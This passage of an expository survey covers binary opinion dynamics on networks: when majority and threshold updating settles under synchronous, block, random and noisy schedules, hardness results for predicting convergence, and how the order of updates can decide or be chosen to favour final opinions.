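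- Nobody with opinion 1 wants to change, because the second phase has run to its end.
- Anyone who gave up opinion 1 in the second phase has no more reason to hold it now than when they left it.
- Any other agent who still wanted to change to 1 could have done so at the end of the first phase, when 1 had at least as much support, and would not have changed back. The safe set could then have been larger, which contradicts the choice.

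In plain majority voting on any finite one-way network, some order of single updates always leads to stable opinions. By the general result of Devismes and colleagues, single updates in random order therefore settle with probability one.

Opinions can settle under asynchronous updating even when some agents distrust others. An influence loop is a closed chain of agents in which each listens to the one before. Jakubczyk proved in *Stochastic Stability of Nonsymmetric Threshold Networks* that asynchronous updating reaches a stable profile with probability one if the product of the weights around every influence loop is zero or positive, so that any distrust cancels out. In any part of the network where everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, this condition divides the members into two camps, with trust inside each camp and distrust between them. Swapping the names of the two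 opinions for one camp makes every weight positive, so Alon's theorem applies. Parts that listen to other parts settle after them, because agents who have stopped changing only add a fixed amount to their listeners' thresholds.

Jakubczyk's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three mutually distrustful agents from the previous section form a loop with a negative product, yet their opinions settle when they take turns updating.

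### Networks on which synchronous updating always stops

Opinions always settle in a network without influence loops. Agents who listen to nobody never change, so those who listen only to them soon settle too, and so on down the chain. This reasoning works for any fair schedule. For synchronous majority voting, *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-Complete* (Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues, 2020) shows that the exact limit on the number of steps is the number of links in the longest chain of influence. Robert had earlier proved that a network of on-off elements has exactly one stable profile, and always ends there, if no element depends on itself, even indirectly. *On the convergence of Boolean automata networks without negative cycles* takes this theorem as its starting point.

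Some networks with loops also always settle. Grandi (2017), in *Opinion Diffusion as Aggregation*, lists a class for majority voting in which no two loops share an agent and every agent on a loop has an even number of influencers. One of these influencers is on the loop, so an odd number are outside it. Once the outside influencers have settled, a majority of them share an opinion, and the influencer on the loop can at most create a tie, which leaves the agent's opinion unchanged. The agent can then change only to the majority's opinion, so it changes at most once more.

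Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Stability in Binary Opinion Diffusion*, stated a necessary and sufficient condition for stability in terms of coalitions. A winning coalition for Ana is a set of agents who can make her accept a proposal by all accepting it, and a veto coalition is a set who can make her reject it by all rejecting it. If she accepts only when at least four of five friends do, any four of them are a winning coalition and any two are a veto coalition. A profile is stable exactly when the accepters form a winning coalition for every accepter and the rejecters form a veto coalition for every rejecter. According to Grandi, the theorem covers every rule that treats issues separately and under which extra support for a proposal never turns acceptance into rejection. Whether the process stops then depends on how the coalitions relate to the network and the starting profile.

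The condition is easiest to check if each agent copies exactly one agent, possibly itself. Starting from anyone and moving from each agent to the one it copies, one must eventually come round to an agent already visited. Each connected part of the network therefore contains exactly one loop, and nobody on it listens to anyone outside. Synchronous updating passes the opinions round the loop, while everyone else receives them after a delay. In *Liquid Democracy*, Christoff and Grossi used this to prove two results:

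- From a given starting profile, opinions settle exactly when no loop contains two agents who disagree.
- They settle from every starting profile exactly when no loop has more than one agent.

When opinions settle, everyone in a connected part has the same opinion as the members of its loop. Under this rule, opinions therefore settle exactly when each connected part reaches consensus, which is not true of majority voting.

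Christoff and Grossi's *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (2017) applies opinion copying to liquid democracy, in which a voter can pass their vote to a delegate, who can pass it on again. If the delegations form a loop, nobody in it casts a vote, and the usual remedy is to discard those votes and any passed to the loop from outside. If voters instead copied their delegates' opinions, some of these votes would count, because a loop whose members already agree has a clear opinion. In the paper, the settled opinions then go to an ordinary majority vote.

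It is far easier to guarantee that opinions settle when influence is mutual. Christoff and Grossi showed that if agents listen to each other mutually and change only when everyone they listen to disagrees with them, synchronous updating fails to settle only if every linked pair disagrees in some connected part of the network. Two linked agents who agree keep each other in place, so their neighbours can change at most once. Once those neighbours have settled, the same limit applies to their own neighbours, and so on outwards. A triangle of agents who all listen to each other therefore guarantees that its part of the network settles, since two of the three must agree. The one-way ring of three can cycle, although it also has an odd number of agents.

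### Why there is no quick general test

Chistikov and colleagues proved that deciding whether synchronous majority voting on a one-way network settles is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

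The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can solve it with very little memory, though it may take a very long time. The computer stores the current profile, simulates the steps and counts them. If opinions are still changing after 2ⁿ steps, a profile must have repeated, so they will never settle.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in the class, Chistikov and colleagues built networks that imitate a computer with limited memory. Majority voting treats 0 and 1 alike, so nothing in the network marks either one as "true". A single agent also cannot reverse a signal, since an opinion can only push others toward itself. They therefore represented each signal by a pair of agents who disagree, with one pair serving as the reference, so that (1, 0) means true and (0, 1) means false. Crossing the links from a pair reverses its signal. A vote between two inputs and a constant 0 gives 1 only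 if both inputs are 1, which provides the logical "and". They combined these parts into a layered network that computes the computer's next state from its present state, and connected the last layer back to the first.

The network must also settle if the computer stops. When it stops, the two members of some pair come to agree, which never happens while it is running normally. This fault spreads through a chain of further pairs, called the fuse line, to a group called the alarm. The alarm has an even number of members, who all listen to one another and start out evenly divided. Each member sees more opponents than supporters, so they all switch at every step and remain evenly divided. Other agents also listen to the alarm, but its votes cancel out while it is divided. Once the fault arrives, the alarm's members all come to agree, and everyone else joins them a few steps later. The network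 therefore reaches consensus if the computer stops and keeps changing forever if it doesn't, so predicting whether the network settles is, in general, at least as hard as predicting whether the computer stops.

No agent in these networks needs more than six influencers. Deciding whether a network has any starting profile from which it never settles is equally hard. The results also hold for weighted votes, individual thresholds, and opinions on several issues, including logically connected ones. Shirzadi and colleagues report that deciding whether a group ends in consensus or stays divided is also PSPACE-complete.

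An exact condition such as Christoff and Grossi's can therefore explain why a network settles but cannot, in general, provide a fast way to check whether it will, unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast solution. Often the only option is to run the process, which can take a long time. Shirzadi and colleagues cite weighted one-way networks whose settling time grows exponentially with the number of agents. But these are worst cases. Networks without loops are easy to recognise, and if everyone listens to everyone else, it is enough to count how many agents hold each opinion. An odd number of agents always settles after one step, and an even number fails to settle only if it starts exactly divided. Chistikov and colleagues left open how hard prediction is on random networks.

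Checking a network part by part doesn't work either, because parts that always settle on their own may not settle together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl all listen to one another, and Ana and Ben also listen to Dana, who listens to nobody. Without Dana, the other three would settle within one step, and Dana never changes her opinion. Now suppose Ana and Carl start with 1, and Ben and Dana with 0. Carl's and Dana's opinions cancel out for Ana and Ben, so each copies the other, and under synchronous updating they swap opinions forever. Carl always sees one vote for each side and keeps his opinion. If Ana updates before Ben, she adopts 0, Ben keeps 0, and Carl then switches to 0, so all three agree with Dana.

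The hardness result applies only to synchronous updating. Chistikov and colleagues noted that asynchronous updating raises two separate questions, whether a network settles under some update order and whether it settles under all of them. For majority voting, Alon's theorem shows that some order always works. Even the networks that imitate a computer would settle with probability one if their agents updated one at a time in random order, though perhaps after an enormously long time. Whether a network settles under all fair orders still has to be determined case by case, as the copying ring shows.

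### One nonconformist among conformists

Suppose Ana copies Ben, but Ben always adopts the opposite of Ana's opinion. With Ana's opinion written first, synchronous updating takes (1, 1) to (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and back, a cycle of period four. Updating one person at a time never settles either, because no pair of opinions satisfies both rules. They influence each other, but not symmetrically, since Ana gives Ben a weight of +1 and he gives her −1.

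If everyone is like Ben and adopts the minority opinion among their neighbours, all the weights are −1 and therefore symmetric, so the period-two theorem still holds. The longer cycles come from mixing conformists and nonconformists. Cannings had earlier proved that when everyone listens to everyone, a group with any number of each type can only have periods of one, two or four. Period four occurs only if the two types are equally numerous.

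Haslegrave and Cannings (2017), in *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist*, determined how one nonconformist can affect a network where influence is mutual and all the other agents follow threshold rules. The possible periods under synchronous updating depend on the nonconformist's rule, whether any of its neighbours are linked to each other, and whether agents may count their own opinion as a vote.

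| Nonconformist's rule | Links among its neighbours | Own opinion may count | Possible periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | No | 1, 2, 4 |
| Any | None | Yes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 |
| Minority | Any | No | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 |
| Minority | Any | Yes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 |
| Any | Any | No | Every period except 3 |
| Any | Any | Yes | Every period |

Haslegrave and Cannings adapted the energy argument by leaving the nonconformist out of the sum and adjusting its neighbours' thresholds to allow for its one vote. The new sum still moves in only one direction, so it eventually stops changing. From then on, every agent not linked to the nonconformist either keeps a fixed opinion or alternates. The nonconformist's neighbours do the same, except those for whom its vote is decisive, who copy its opinion from the previous step.

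If no two of the nonconformist's neighbours are linked and nobody counts their own opinion, the nonconformist's next opinion depends only on its own opinion two steps earlier, which reaches it through its neighbours, and, because of this regular pattern, on whether the step is odd or even. With only two opinions available, its opinion on odd steps either settles or switches every time, and the same holds for even steps. The opinions of the whole network therefore repeat after at most four steps.

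Links among the neighbours let their opinions depend on opinions the nonconformist held further in the past. In the networks that Haslegrave and Cannings built to produce arbitrary periods, some of the nonconformist's neighbours stand in a row, each linked to the next. While the nonconformist holds one opinion, that opinion spreads along the row by one agent per step. The nonconformist responds to how many of its neighbours hold each opinion, so it can switch when the spread reaches the end, and the other opinion then spreads back. A longer row takes more steps to cross, which makes the period longer.

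## Schedules between one at a time and all at once

When influence is symmetric, agents who update one at a time eventually stop changing, and agents who all update together end up either stopping or alternating between two states. Many real groups do neither, since people answer messages at unpredictable moments. A mixed schedule can settle a group that would alternate if everyone updated together, but it can also produce cycles much longer than two steps.

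### Updating in blocks

A block schedule divides the agents into blocks that take turns, and all members of a block update together. A round ends when every block has had one turn. Mortveit, in *Limit Cycle Structure for Block-Sequential Threshold Systems*, applies such a schedule to four agents in a ring. They are like the four friends from earlier, except that each also counts their own opinion. Ana, Ben, Carl and Dana start with 1, 0, 1 and 0. If all four update together, they swap opinions forever. If they take turns in alphabetical order, they agree on 0. If Ben and Dana update together and then Ana and Carl do, they agree on 1.

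The energy E explains why the blocks settle here. When several agents change at once, only the links among them and their self-weights can keep E from falling. Ben and Dana are not neighbours, and neither are Ana and Carl, so only the self-weights matter. If these are not negative, E falls at every change, as it does for single updates. The same holds for any block whose members do not listen to one another.

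If members of a block do listen to one another, the stability index S can show whether updating them together could cause a cycle. Goles and colleagues proved that a network with weights of +1 and −1 always settles under a repeating schedule if S is negative for every block and for every smaller group within a block. Each time a group of agents changes together, E falls by at least twice the absolute value of that group's index. The proof doesn't depend on the schedule repeating, so the network also settles if blocks that meet this condition update in an irregular or random order, as long as the schedule is fair. This holds even if the whole network would alternate under synchronous updating.

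If everyone trusts their neighbours and counts their own opinion as one vote, the index of a group of n agents with m links is 2m − 2n − 4ρ, where ρ is the smallest possible number of links between agents who agree. This is −2 for a linked pair or a chain of three, and −4 for a triangle. Blocks therefore always settle if their linked groups have at most three members, which Mortveit proved with a different energy function. Goles and colleagues report that an earlier search through all groups of up to five found only two that can alternate as a whole. One is the ring of four, which has an index of 0. The other is a linked pair in which both agents are linked to the same three others, who are not linked to each other. If the pair holds one opinion and the three hold the other, all five switch at every step.

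With distrust, smaller blocks can cycle. Suppose Ana and Ben distrust each other, both have mutual trust with Carl, and all three count their own opinion. If Ana and Ben hold +1 and Carl holds −1, each of them sees a two-to-one majority against their own opinion. If they update together, all three switch, then switch back, and the cycle repeats. When distrust is allowed, only blocks of one or two are guaranteed not to cycle.

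### Longer cycles from blocks

Mortveit also built a network of six agents in which a block of four swaps opinions forever, even though the other two agents update separately. This happens whatever order the three blocks update in. He conjectured that cycles under block schedules never have a period longer than two.

That conjecture is false. Goles and Montealegre (2014) studied majority voting under block schedules in *Computational complexity of threshold automata networks under different updating schemes*, and their constructions include cycles of any period. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (Goles, Montealegre and colleagues, 2015) gives a compact example, a "clock" of twelve agents with at most three neighbours each, updated in blocks of at most two. Eight of the agents repeat the eight possible three-round patterns, from 000 to 111. The clock's agents ignore their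 own opinions, whereas Mortveit's count them. The clock still works with agents that count their own opinions if each agent is replaced by three copies and every copy is linked to all copies of the original neighbours. A majority of one vote then becomes a majority of three, which an agent's own vote cannot overturn.

Clocks can make signals travel in one direction along two-way links. An agent linked to enough clock agents will follow them regardless of its other neighbours' opinions. If half of these clock agents have the pattern 100 and half have 110, they force the agent to 1 in the first round and 0 in the third, when their votes agree, but leave it free in the second, when their votes cancel. Clocks can therefore reset part of a network after it has passed on its signal, so that the signal cannot flow back.

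With these parts, the 2015 paper shows how majority voting with symmetric influence can imitate a computer with limited memory. Deciding whether a given agent will ever adopt 1 is therefore PSPACE-complete under block schedules. This remains true if nobody has more than 23 neighbours and either no block has more than eight agents or there are no more than eight blocks. When agents update all at once, or one at a time in a fixed order, simulating a polynomial number of steps is enough to answer the same question.

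### A three-step schedule with very long cycles

An even simpler rule can produce very long cycles if agents may update more than once per round. Under the unanimity rule, an agent adopts 1 if all its neighbours hold 1 and adopts 0 otherwise. With symmetric influence this is a threshold rule, so under synchronous updating opinions settle into a period of one or two. Ríos Wilson and Theyssier (2021), in *On Symmetry versus Asynchronism*, proved that the same rule can produce cycles longer than any polynomial in the number of agents under a repeating three-step schedule.

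Six agents in a ring have the roles A, B, C, A, B, C. All A's and B's update at the first step, all B's and C's at the second, and all C's and A's at the third. Initially, only the first A holds a 0.

| After step | A | B | C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (A and B update) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (B and C update) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (C and A update) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

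Each step repeats the copying pair's swap. At the first step, A's other neighbour and B's other neighbour both hold 1. Under the unanimity rule, a neighbour holding 1 has no effect on the result, so A and B copy each other and the 0 moves from A to B. The next step pairs B with C and moves the 0 to C. The links have no direction, so the order of the steps determines which way the 0 travels. Running the three steps in reverse order sends a 0 held by an A the other way round the ring.

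Each full round moves the 0 three places, so a ring of 3k agents returns to its starting profile after k rounds. Under synchronous updating, the six agents in the table would instead reach 010101 within two steps and then alternate between it and 101010.

As with one-way copying, separate rings of different prime lengths give much longer cycles. Replacing each agent in the earlier set of six rings with a group of A, B and C, and starting each ring with a single 0, gives 123 agents with a period of 30,030 rounds, or 90,090 steps. If the construction uses every prime up to some limit, the period for n agents grows roughly like e^√(n ln n / 3), which is slower than exponential growth in n but faster than any power of n.

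Ríos Wilson and Theyssier also designed junctions that split one signal into two or combine two signals into one, which is 1 only if both are 1. Two-way links under the three-step schedule can therefore imitate any one-way network that follows the unanimity rule. Their paper also compares this schedule with simpler ones and considers agents who count the opinions of neighbours they distrust as reversed.

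| Unanimity rule with | All together | In blocks, once per round | Each agent at its own fixed interval | Any repeating schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust only | Limited | Limited | Limited | Longer than any polynomial |
| Distrust, but everyone trusts a neighbour | Limited | Limited | Any network | Any network |
| Any mixture of trust and distrust | Limited | Any network | Any network | Any network |

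"Limited" means that the period has an upper limit that depends on the schedule but not on the number of agents. "Any network" means that the agents can imitate every network with a finite number of opinions per agent, and so can produce exponentially long cycles.

The result in the top row depends on uneven spacing between updates. In the three-step schedule, each agent updates twice in a row and then misses a step. The first update receives the 0 and the second clears it. This way of passing the 0 along fails if each agent updates at its own fixed interval. Two neighbours who both hold 0 keep each other at 0 forever, so in a cycle neighbours can never hold 0 at the same time. Ríos Wilson and Theyssier show that, with fixed intervals, neighbours who keep changing must update in step with each other. The period is at most twice the least common multiple of the agents' intervals.

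A long cycle can begin after a short wait. With trust only and a three-step schedule, the group enters its cycle after a number of steps proportional to n² at most. But symmetric networks with unequal weights may take exponentially many steps to reach a stable profile or a two-cycle. Goles and Martinez (1989), in *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating*, built networks that need at least 2^(n/3) synchronous steps, or 2^(n/6) in a fixed order of single updates. For a fixed rotation, *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) gives an upper limit of n · 2ⁿ single updates.

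*Beyond Fixed Points* (2026), a paper on artificial memory, also uses separate rings of different lengths. Each position in a one-way ring is a block of model neurons, and each neuron adopts the majority opinion of the block before it. The neurons in each block soon agree, and their shared opinions then circulate around the ring. Because each neuron follows a majority, a few faulty neurons cannot stop the rotation.

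Comparing profiles only at the end of each round can miss a cycle, as in the earlier ring of five agents. Perrot and colleagues give another example, a one-way ring of n agents in which one agent adopts the opposite of the opinion it sees and the rest copy what they see, so no profile is stable. But if every opinion travels round the ring twice in each round, the contrary agent reverses it twice, and each of the 2ⁿ profiles is the same at the end of a round as at the start.

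### When each agent updates at random

In one intermediate schedule, each agent independently updates at each step with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, so any number of agents may update at once, from none to all. With majority voting and symmetric influence, opinions under this schedule eventually stop changing with probability one.

The proof adapts the earlier argument for agents picked one at a time at random. In any profile that isn't stable, at least one agent wants to change, and the probability that this agent updates and nobody else does is

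q = p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is greater than zero. Such a change lowers the energy. Let M be the largest number of energy-lowering single changes that can follow one another, which in plain majority voting is at most n²/4. From any profile, the group therefore reaches a stable profile within M steps with probability at least q^M, and the probability that it is still unsettled after kM steps is at most (1 − q^M)ᵏ.

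The same argument covers plain majority voting on a one-way network, where by Alon's theorem some order of single updates always leads to rest.

The copying pair agree as soon as exactly one of them updates, which has probability 2p(1 − p) at each step. This takes two steps on average when p = ½ and about 50 when p = 0.99.

In large groups the wait can be far longer. Suppose two panels have 100 members each, and each member follows the majority of the other panel. One panel starts with +1 and the other with −1, and each member updates with probability ¾ at each step. After the first step, about 75 members of each panel have switched, so both majorities have reversed. The members who update next therefore adopt their panel's original opinion. The majorities keep reversing, with about 80 members of each panel holding the new majority opinion after each later step. By Hoeffding's inequality,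 a standard limit on how far such numbers stray from their averages, the probability that this alternation breaks down within a million steps is below 5%. The panels will eventually settle with probability one, but an observer would probably see only the alternation.

### Copying a random neighbour

In the voter model, an agent who updates adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour, even if the schedule is fixed. An agent updating alone may therefore adopt an opinion that only one of its many neighbours holds.

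Agents that update one at a time in random order on a connected network with mutual links reach consensus with probability one. The argument for random timing also applies here, since from any profile one agent's opinion can spread to its neighbours, then to theirs, until everyone has it.

The probability that opinion 1 wins is its share of the starting opinions, if each agent counts in proportion to its number of neighbours. Let dᵢ be the number of agent i's neighbours and consider the sum of dᵢxᵢ over all agents. When agent i updates, its expected new opinion is the average of its neighbours' opinions. Multiplying this by dᵢ gives their total, so the expected change in the sum, averaged over who updates, is

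(1/n) Σᵢ (Σⱼ xⱼ − dᵢxᵢ),

where the inner sum covers i's neighbours. Each opinion xⱼ appears once for each of j's neighbours, so the two parts cancel and the expected sum never changes. At consensus the sum is either zero or its maximum, and the chance of the maximum must match the starting share. In a group where nine people are each linked only to one central person, the central person's opinion wins half the time even if all nine others disagree.

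Under synchronous copying, the same group can keep changing opinions forever. If the centre holds 1 and the others hold 0, the centre must copy a 0 and the others must copy the 1, so they swap opinions at every step. The same happens on any two-sided network, where every link joins an agent on one side to an agent on the other, if each side starts out unanimous and the two sides disagree.

Other starting profiles can lead to the same alternation. The left side's opinions determine what the right side can adopt next, and these in turn determine what the left side can adopt one step later. The right side's starting opinions begin a second process in the same way. The two processes never mix, and each ends with a single opinion. Let α be the starting share of opinion 1 on the left side and β its share on the right, again counting agents by their number of neighbours. The processes end with opinion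 1 with probabilities α and β, so the group alternates forever with probability

α(1 − β) + β(1 − α).

If all agents choose their starting opinions by tossing a fair coin, the probability that opinions end up alternating forever is exactly ½, however large the group is. Choosing a neighbour at random does not remove the alternation, because every neighbour is on the other side. If a connected network contains a loop with an odd number of links, it cannot be split into two such sides, so the two processes mix and synchronous copying reaches consensus with probability one.

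### Noise in the majority rule

Now suppose that agents sometimes go against the majority. In the model that Roy Glauber introduced in 1963 to describe magnets, one agent at a time updates and adopts +1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2βhᵢ)),

where hᵢ is its margin and β (now a measure of reliability) says how closely the agent follows it. At β = 0 the agent tosses a fair coin, and as β grows it follows the majority almost always. Zhou and Lipowsky (2007), in *Activity patterns on random scale-free networks*, note that majority voting with random tie-breaking is the noiseless limit of this rule. Researchers have since fitted noisy rules of this kind to groups of language models.

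With noise, an updating agent has some chance of adopting either opinion, whatever its neighbours hold, so the group can move from any profile to any other. A profile that would be stable without noise becomes one that the group rarely leaves. In the long run, the share of time the group spends in each profile approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on the starting profile.

For symmetric influence without self-weights, and with agents picked uniformly at random, Glauber's rule makes the long-run probability of a profile x proportional to e^(−βE(x)). If two profiles differ only in agent i's opinion, the one with +1 has energy lower by 2hᵢ, so the formula makes it e^(2βhᵢ) times as likely as the other. When picked, agent i is also e^(2βhᵢ) times as likely to adopt +1 as −1. Moves between the two profiles are therefore equally frequent in both directions, so the distribution stays the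 same.

William Little's model of the brain, published in 1974, uses the same probabilities but updates all agents at once. In 1984 Pierre Peretto found its long-run distribution for symmetric influence, which is proportional to

e^(−β Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ) · Πᵢ 2 cosh(βhᵢ(x)).

The two-profile energy F explains this formula. Multiplying the formula for a profile x by the probability that x leads to y in one step cancels the cosh terms and leaves a number proportional to e^(−βF), where F is computed from x and y. Because influence is symmetric, F is the same whichever profile comes first. Moves from x to y are therefore as common as moves from y to x, so the distribution stays the same. The energy used to prove that single updates settle thus also gives their long-run distribution under noise, and F serves both purposes for parallel updates.

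The two distributions can differ greatly. Suppose Ana and Ben copy each other, but each makes a mistake 5% of the time. Under single updates they agree 95% of the time, because whoever updated last copied the other correctly with that probability. Under parallel updates they agree only half the time, however small the chance of a mistake, as long as it isn't zero. This is because agreement and disagreement are equally likely to persist. Either continues after the next step if both copy correctly or both make a mistake, which has a probability of 0.905 at the 5% rate. A spell of disagreement then lasts about ten steps on average.

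This applies to every two-sided network. An agent's margin depends only on the other side, so Peretto's formula splits into one factor for the left side's opinions and one for the right's. The two sides are therefore statistically independent in the long run under parallel updates. Summing Glauber's distribution over all possible opinions of one side gives the factor for the other, so each side on its own has the same long-run distribution under both schedules. However, the two sides usually agree under single updates and agree only by chance under parallel ones.

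Noise can also move a group out of a disagreement that would otherwise be permanent. The six friends in two circles of three, each linked to one person in the other circle, have energy −3 when the circles disagree and −9 at consensus. With β = 1 and single updates, each consensus profile is about 400 (e⁶) times as likely in the long run as each split profile. With less noise this ratio is larger, but the friends also take longer to leave a split, since somebody must first go against a two-to-one majority.

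Updating one agent at a time can rule out regular oscillations in large groups. If everybody can influence everybody else and all follow the same noisy rule, the share of agents with opinion A changes by at most 1/n per update. In a very large group the share moves smoothly, and its current value determines whether it rises or falls. It therefore cannot oscillate regularly, because it would have to pass the same value in both directions. *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (Jędrzejewski and Mendes, 2026) extends this result to groups whose members differ permanently in how often they use one of two ways of deciding, such as conforming and acting independently. Oscillations cannot arise in these groups if the switching rates meet a balancing condition, for example if the probabilities of switching from A to B and from B to A have the same sum for both ways of deciding. These arguments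 do not apply to synchronous updating, where the share can jump past a resting value.

### When the simulation's clock makes the pattern

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May reported simulations of co-operators and defectors on a square grid. Each player plays a game with itself and its eight nearest neighbours. For each co-operator among these nine, a co-operator earns 1 point and a defector earns b points, where b > 1 measures the temptation to defect. All players then simultaneously adopt the strategy of whoever scored highest among the nine. For some values of b, a single defector among co-operators produces an ever-changing, kaleidoscopic pattern in which both strategies persist.

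In *Evolutionary games and computer simulations* (1993), Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected that simulations in which everyone acts at once could be misleading, because real populations rarely have a common clock. When they repeated the simulation from the same start and with the same temptation, but with players updating at different times, defectors took over the whole grid.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* (1994). They agreed that the patterns depend on timing but disputed that co-operation does. When they simulated one player updating at a time, the two strategies still coexisted over a range of temptations, including in versions where the highest scorer did not always win.

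A small example supports both sides. Let b = 1.2 and start with one defector on a large grid. The defector scores 9.6, more than any co-operator, so under synchronous updating its eight neighbours all become defectors. The centre of this block now scores 0, the corners 6 and the other four 3.6. Co-operators next to the block score up to 8, so every defector except the centre becomes a co-operator again. The grid then alternates forever between one defector and nine.

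If the players update one at a time, the first neighbour of the defector to update becomes a defector too. Both defectors now score 8.4. Neither wants to change, because the co-operators next to them score at most 8. Nobody else wants to defect, because every neighbouring co-operator is also next to another co-operator who scores 9. The group settles with two defectors. Co-operation therefore survives under both schedules, but the blinking happens only when everyone updates at once.

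Given this dispute, it is useful to run a simulation under several schedules and trust only the findings that survive, but the two panels show that this test can mislead. Their alternation would survive a million steps of fairly irregular timing, although it would eventually end. Updating one at a time isn't a neutral standard either, because a fixed order can create its own cycles, as it does when agents copy in a one-way ring. The appropriate schedule also depends on what the model represents. Animals that breed once a year and committee members who vote by simultaneous ballot do have a common clock.

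Sometimes the schedule makes little difference. Zhou and Lipowsky compared synchronous and random single updates for majority voting on networks where the number of agents with k neighbours falls off in proportion to k^(−γ), so a few agents have very many neighbours. Their theory predicted that the time a disordered group takes to become orderly would grow with the logarithm of the number of agents if γ is above 2.5 and would not depend on the number of agents if γ is lower. In simulations that allowed at most one link between each pair of agents and no self-links, both schedules gave very similar results and matched the prediction for γ = 2.25 and γ = 2.6. In simulations that allowed repeated links and self-links, the results differed somewhat between schedules.

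## How the order of updates decides the final opinions

When influence is mutual and agents follow the majority one at a time, their opinions always settle. But most networks have many stable sets of opinions, and the order of updates determines which one the agents reach. Whoever controls the order can therefore help one side. Even a random order can lead a well-informed group to the wrong answer.

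### Many stable profiles

In a ring where agents keep their opinion when their neighbours are split, a profile is stable if every agent agrees with at least one neighbour. A ring of ten has 122 such profiles and a ring of thirty has 1,860,500, but only two in each ring are consensus. *On the complexity of reasoning about opinion diffusion under majority dynamics* (Auletta and Ferraioli, 2020) shows that, for networks in general, it is NP-hard to decide whether any stable profile other than consensus exists. The problem is manageable on tree-like networks.

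In the earlier ring of four, the first person to change decided the outcome, but with six people it takes two changes. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carl, Dana, Eva and Finn hold 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and Ana goes first and adopts 0. Finn, Ana and Ben now all hold 0 and will never change again. If Carl or Eva changes next, everyone ends up with 0. If Dana changes next, she joins Carl and Eva at 1, and the ring stays split three against three. If the order is random, consensus on 0, consensus on 1 and an even split each have probability 1/3.

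### Choosing the order to help one opinion

A social media company can influence the order in which people update their opinions by delaying when they see each other's posts. Bredereck and Elkind mention this possibility in *Manipulating Opinion Diffusion in Social Networks*, but don't claim that any company uses it to promote opinions. They asked which order leaves the most agents with opinion 1. It is the two-phase order described earlier, in which all possible changes from 0 to 1 happen first.

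The proof has two steps. First, no order can give opinion 1 to an agent who lacks it at the end of the first phase. Suppose some other order did, and consider the first such agent to adopt 1. Everyone who held 1 just before then also holds it at the end of the first phase, so a majority of the agent's neighbours do too, and the first phase would not have ended yet.

Second, take any stable profile that some order can reach. Every agent who holds 1 in that profile keeps it through the second phase. If one of them were the first to switch to 0, most of its neighbours would already hold 0. Those neighbours would also hold 0 in the stable profile, so the profile would not be stable. The two-phase order therefore gives opinion 1 to every agent who holds it in any such profile.

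Reversing the two phases gives the least favourable order. A computer can find both orders in time at most proportional to the number of agents times the number of links. Letting several agents update together cannot give a better result than the most favourable order or a worse one than the least favourable. If the two orders lead to the same profile, timing cannot affect the opinions the group settles on.

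It is much harder to decide whether some order of updates leads to one particular stable profile. Bredereck and Elkind proved that this problem is NP-complete when agents update one at a time, even if no two agents are more than 12 links apart. The problem is easy on a ring or a chain, because two neighbours who agree can never change. On these networks, the target is reachable exactly when it is stable, every agent who must change starts out disagreeing with all their neighbours, and no two agents who must change are neighbours.

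Given a limited budget, it is NP-complete to decide whether bribing agents or removing links can bring a required number of agents to opinion 1. This holds for both the most and the least favourable update order. If the network has no loops, both problems can be solved efficiently.

Even with more than two opinions, majority updates eventually stop whatever their order, as *Single-Peaked Opinion Updates* (2022) recounts. The paper proves the same for agents who rank options along a shared left-right scale and combine their neighbours' rankings by either of two standard voting rules. But with more than two opinions, it is NP-hard to decide whether some order leads to consensus, as Auletta and Ferraioli showed in *On the complexity of opinion consensus under majority dynamics* (2019).

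### When a minority can win

Suppose five friends sit in a ring. Ana and Carl hold opinion 1, while Ben, Dana and Eva hold 0. If Ben goes first, he adopts 1 because he sits between Ana and Carl. No one changes after that, so the opinion that began in the minority ends up held by three of the five. If Ana goes first, she adopts 0 because both her neighbours hold it. Carl then does the same, and everyone holds 0.

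*Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks* (Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2014) proves that almost every network has a set of starting opinions from which a minority opinion can become the majority. If the number of agents is odd, the only exceptions are a network with no links and one in which everyone is linked to everyone. If the number is even, the minority opinion only has to end with at least half the agents, and a few nearly complete networks are also exceptions.

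For an odd number n, the proof divides the agents into groups of (n + 1)/2 and (n − 1)/2 with as few links as possible between them. Each member of the larger group then has at least as many links within that group as to the smaller one. If a member had more links to the smaller group, moving it there would give two groups of the same sizes with fewer links between them.

Suppose one member of the larger group has more links inside the group than outside it. Let the rest of the group start with 1 and everyone else, including this member, start with 0. Opinion 1 is then one agent short of a majority. If this member updates first, it adopts 1. From then on, at least half the neighbours of each member of the larger group share its opinion, so none of the members ever changes, whatever the order. In the ring of five, this member is Ben. If there is no such member, a slightly different division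 works, except in the networks listed above.

One chosen update is therefore enough here, and two are enough for an even number of agents. But the minority must start out almost as large as the majority. Deciding whether a network has a winning minority of less than a quarter of the agents is NP-hard. If the starting profile is known, the two-phase order quickly shows whether the minority can win.

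In some networks, a tiny minority can win over everyone else. For example, if one central agent holds 0 and all its neighbours, who listen to nobody else, hold 1, everyone ends up with 0 when the neighbours update first. Auletta, Ferraioli and Greco showed in *Reasoning about Consensus when Opinions Diffuse through Majority Dynamics* that in every network, half the agents, if suitably chosen, can win over the other half.

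### Announcing opinions in random order

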